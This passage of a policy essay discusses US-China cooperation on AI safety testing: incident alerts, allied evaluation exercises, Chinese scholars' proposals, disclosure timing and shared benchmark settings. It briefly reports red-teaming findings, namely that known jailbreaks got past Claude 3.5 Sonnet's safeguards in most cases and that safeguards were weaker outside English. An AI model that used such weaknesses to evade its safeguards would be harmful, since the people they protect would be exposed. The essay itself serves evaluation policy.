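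A channel also helps only if the other government answers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. It quotes Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thought a notification system was easily achievable but doubted that the two countries would use it effectively.

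Harjani also pointed out that the plan left out the companies. This is a serious gap, because a government can't report an accident it hasn't heard about. California law already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is quick enough for a regulator's records but far too slow for a crisis between two governments. Yuyuan Tantian reported that California state senator Jerry McNerney thought his state could move ahead of the federal government and build trust with China first. California can collect reports from companies and talk to Chinese officials, but it can't speak for Washington in a military crisis.

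### What the US and its allies agree before testing

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 rested on an arrangement more than two years old. In April 2024, the US and Britain signed a memorandum promising to develop tests together, share information and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model.

Later that year, the two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They needed agreements with the companies as well as with each other. The institutes published their finding that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. Cooperation with a developer can still lead to an unfavorable report, although the developer usually sees the results first.

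For Kimi K3, the partnership let the institutes combine tests of single attacks with tests on a simulated company network, compare the model with leading closed models and publish one set of conclusions. But an agreement with Moonshot would have helped most. If Moonshot had given them the weights a week early, the institutes could probably have run more tests on their own computers and still reported before the public release.

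China is not a member of the larger allied group, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US helped launch the network in November 2024 with nine other members, including Britain, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore.

In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, specialists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a given text. The members had agreed on one model and common tasks, yet they found that small differences in method could change the results. American and Chinese testers haven't agreed on anything in advance, so part of any disagreement between their reports may come from settings that neither report lists.

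Singapore led a second exercise, which covered ten languages and five kinds of harm, including privacy violations and violent crime. The members translated the same prompts, and speakers of each language checked the answers. Safeguards were on average slightly weaker outside English, and an AI model used to grade the answers still needed human reviewers. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, so the network has tested how models behave in Chinese without any institute from mainland China taking part.

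These exercises required relatively little trust. The first used a downloadable model and harmless topics, so no member had to reveal a national secret or give anyone access to a closed system. The US and China could do the same with one open-weight model from each country. They would learn little about the most dangerous models, but they would find out whether their testers get the same results from the same tests.

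### The case for technical exchange

Several Chinese scholars want exchanges on model evaluation. Xiao considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers a few narrow topics, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises and a shared vocabulary. Concordia AI's survey of Chinese experts also covers Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who wants the two countries to share incident reports and their methods for evaluating and attacking models.

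Cai said the exchange must be reciprocal and that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments or rules that the US defines by itself. By that standard, more CAISI reports would not replace an exchange, because China would still have no part in deciding what to measure.

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, would build on the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons by adding more detailed methods for assessing and controlling risks. He also thinks incident notices require less trust than most forms of cooperation. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides could set up such a system without first trusting each other's intentions, as long as they recognise that both are vulnerable.

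These scholars don't speak for the Chinese government, whose priorities partly differ. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to continue the bilateral dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN is a reasonable place to discuss general principles but would be a poor place to share an unpatched weakness, since every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

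On the American side, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could slow it. Abiri's article goes further than either government's agenda by proposing that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging test methods would help with that, but the two governments would also have to decide which results should stop a release.

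### The case for narrow talks and continued pressure

Other Americans want to talk to China about a few dangers while doing everything else they can to stay ahead. Bessent, for example, welcomed the agreement on military decisions and in the same interview called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

The two governments have sensible reasons to keep the talks narrow. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions doesn't help the other side build a better model, but detailed feedback on evaluations might. Officials can also finish a short list of topics before the next election or trade dispute interrupts them. And a government that expects its rival to break promises will prefer agreements that do it little harm if the rival breaks them.

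The main objection is that pressure makes Beijing less willing to talk about safety. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. Pressure didn't prevent narrow talks in 2026, however. The first AI dialogue took place less than two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and the presidents reached their understanding on military AI three days after the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. But none of the announced agreements covered testing, and pressure may well be one reason.

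### Does the US need Chinese cooperation to test Chinese models?

CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model, run it in private and measure its most dangerous capabilities without giving China anything in return or relying on Chinese officials' claims. No prominent expert is known to argue outright that such testing makes Chinese cooperation unnecessary, but the argument deserves an answer because officials could act on it without stating it.

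Published evaluations can mostly replace an agreed exchange for models that have already been released. A Chinese government report on GLM-5.2's hacking skills would add little to what CAISI and UK AISI found on their own. Published evaluations are not a substitute when the danger arises before release or when only the developer can act. CAISI couldn't have made Moonshot delay Kimi K3, and it cannot see an accident inside a Chinese laboratory.

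China has more to gain from an exchange of results, because its testers can't download the strongest American models. That weakens its bargaining position on test data. Beijing can instead offer to act, for example by asking a company to delay a release, tighten its online service or report an accident. Washington may eventually want those actions more than additional test results.

### Smaller steps

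A tester can give a developer advance notice without any agreement. In ordinary software security, researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A delay that long makes little sense for an open-weight model that is already public, because businesses running it need to know about the flaw. A few days would be enough to catch a mistake in the test set-up. If the weights haven't been released, the developer has much more to gain from an early warning, and the tester should give notice as soon as it is confident of the result.

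Advance notice would be hard to fit within the 72-hour deadline that the think tank CNAS proposed. Testers would have to finish within about two days to give the company even one day to reply.

Publishing the company's answer beside the results would take almost no effort. If Z.ai thought that CAISI's software had put GLM-5.2 at a disadvantage, it could explain why, and readers could judge the explanation. A company might use its reply for advertising, so the testers could limit replies to questions of fact and method. They could also list any changes they made in response. The joint Kimi K3 assessment already gives the date of its August update, so a short list of corrections would be a small addition.

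The two sides could also agree on settings for tests that both already use. For a hacking benchmark, they would specify the software, the number of attempts, the limit on messages or tokens, and whether filters are on. Shared settings wouldn't prevent a model from memorising public answers, so a third party that both sides accept, perhaps in Singapore, could keep a private set of questions and run it on models from both countries.

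Reruns would show whether the agreement worked, but only if testers repeat each task enough times. Suppose two laboratories each try a model once on 40 tasks, and the model has a 25% chance of success on each. The standard error is about 7 percentage points for each score and about 10 for the difference between them, so the two scores could differ by nearly 20 points through chance alone. With ten attempts at each task, this figure falls to about 6 points, and a larger difference would suggest that something in the set-up was wrong.

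GLM-5.2 would be a good model to start with, since its weights are public and its two American scores on ExploitBench differ. Officials might be nervous about comparing records of working attacks on Chrome, so they could begin with SWE-Bench Verified. Its tasks are ordinary software repairs, and CAISI's scores on it tend to be lower than other testers'.
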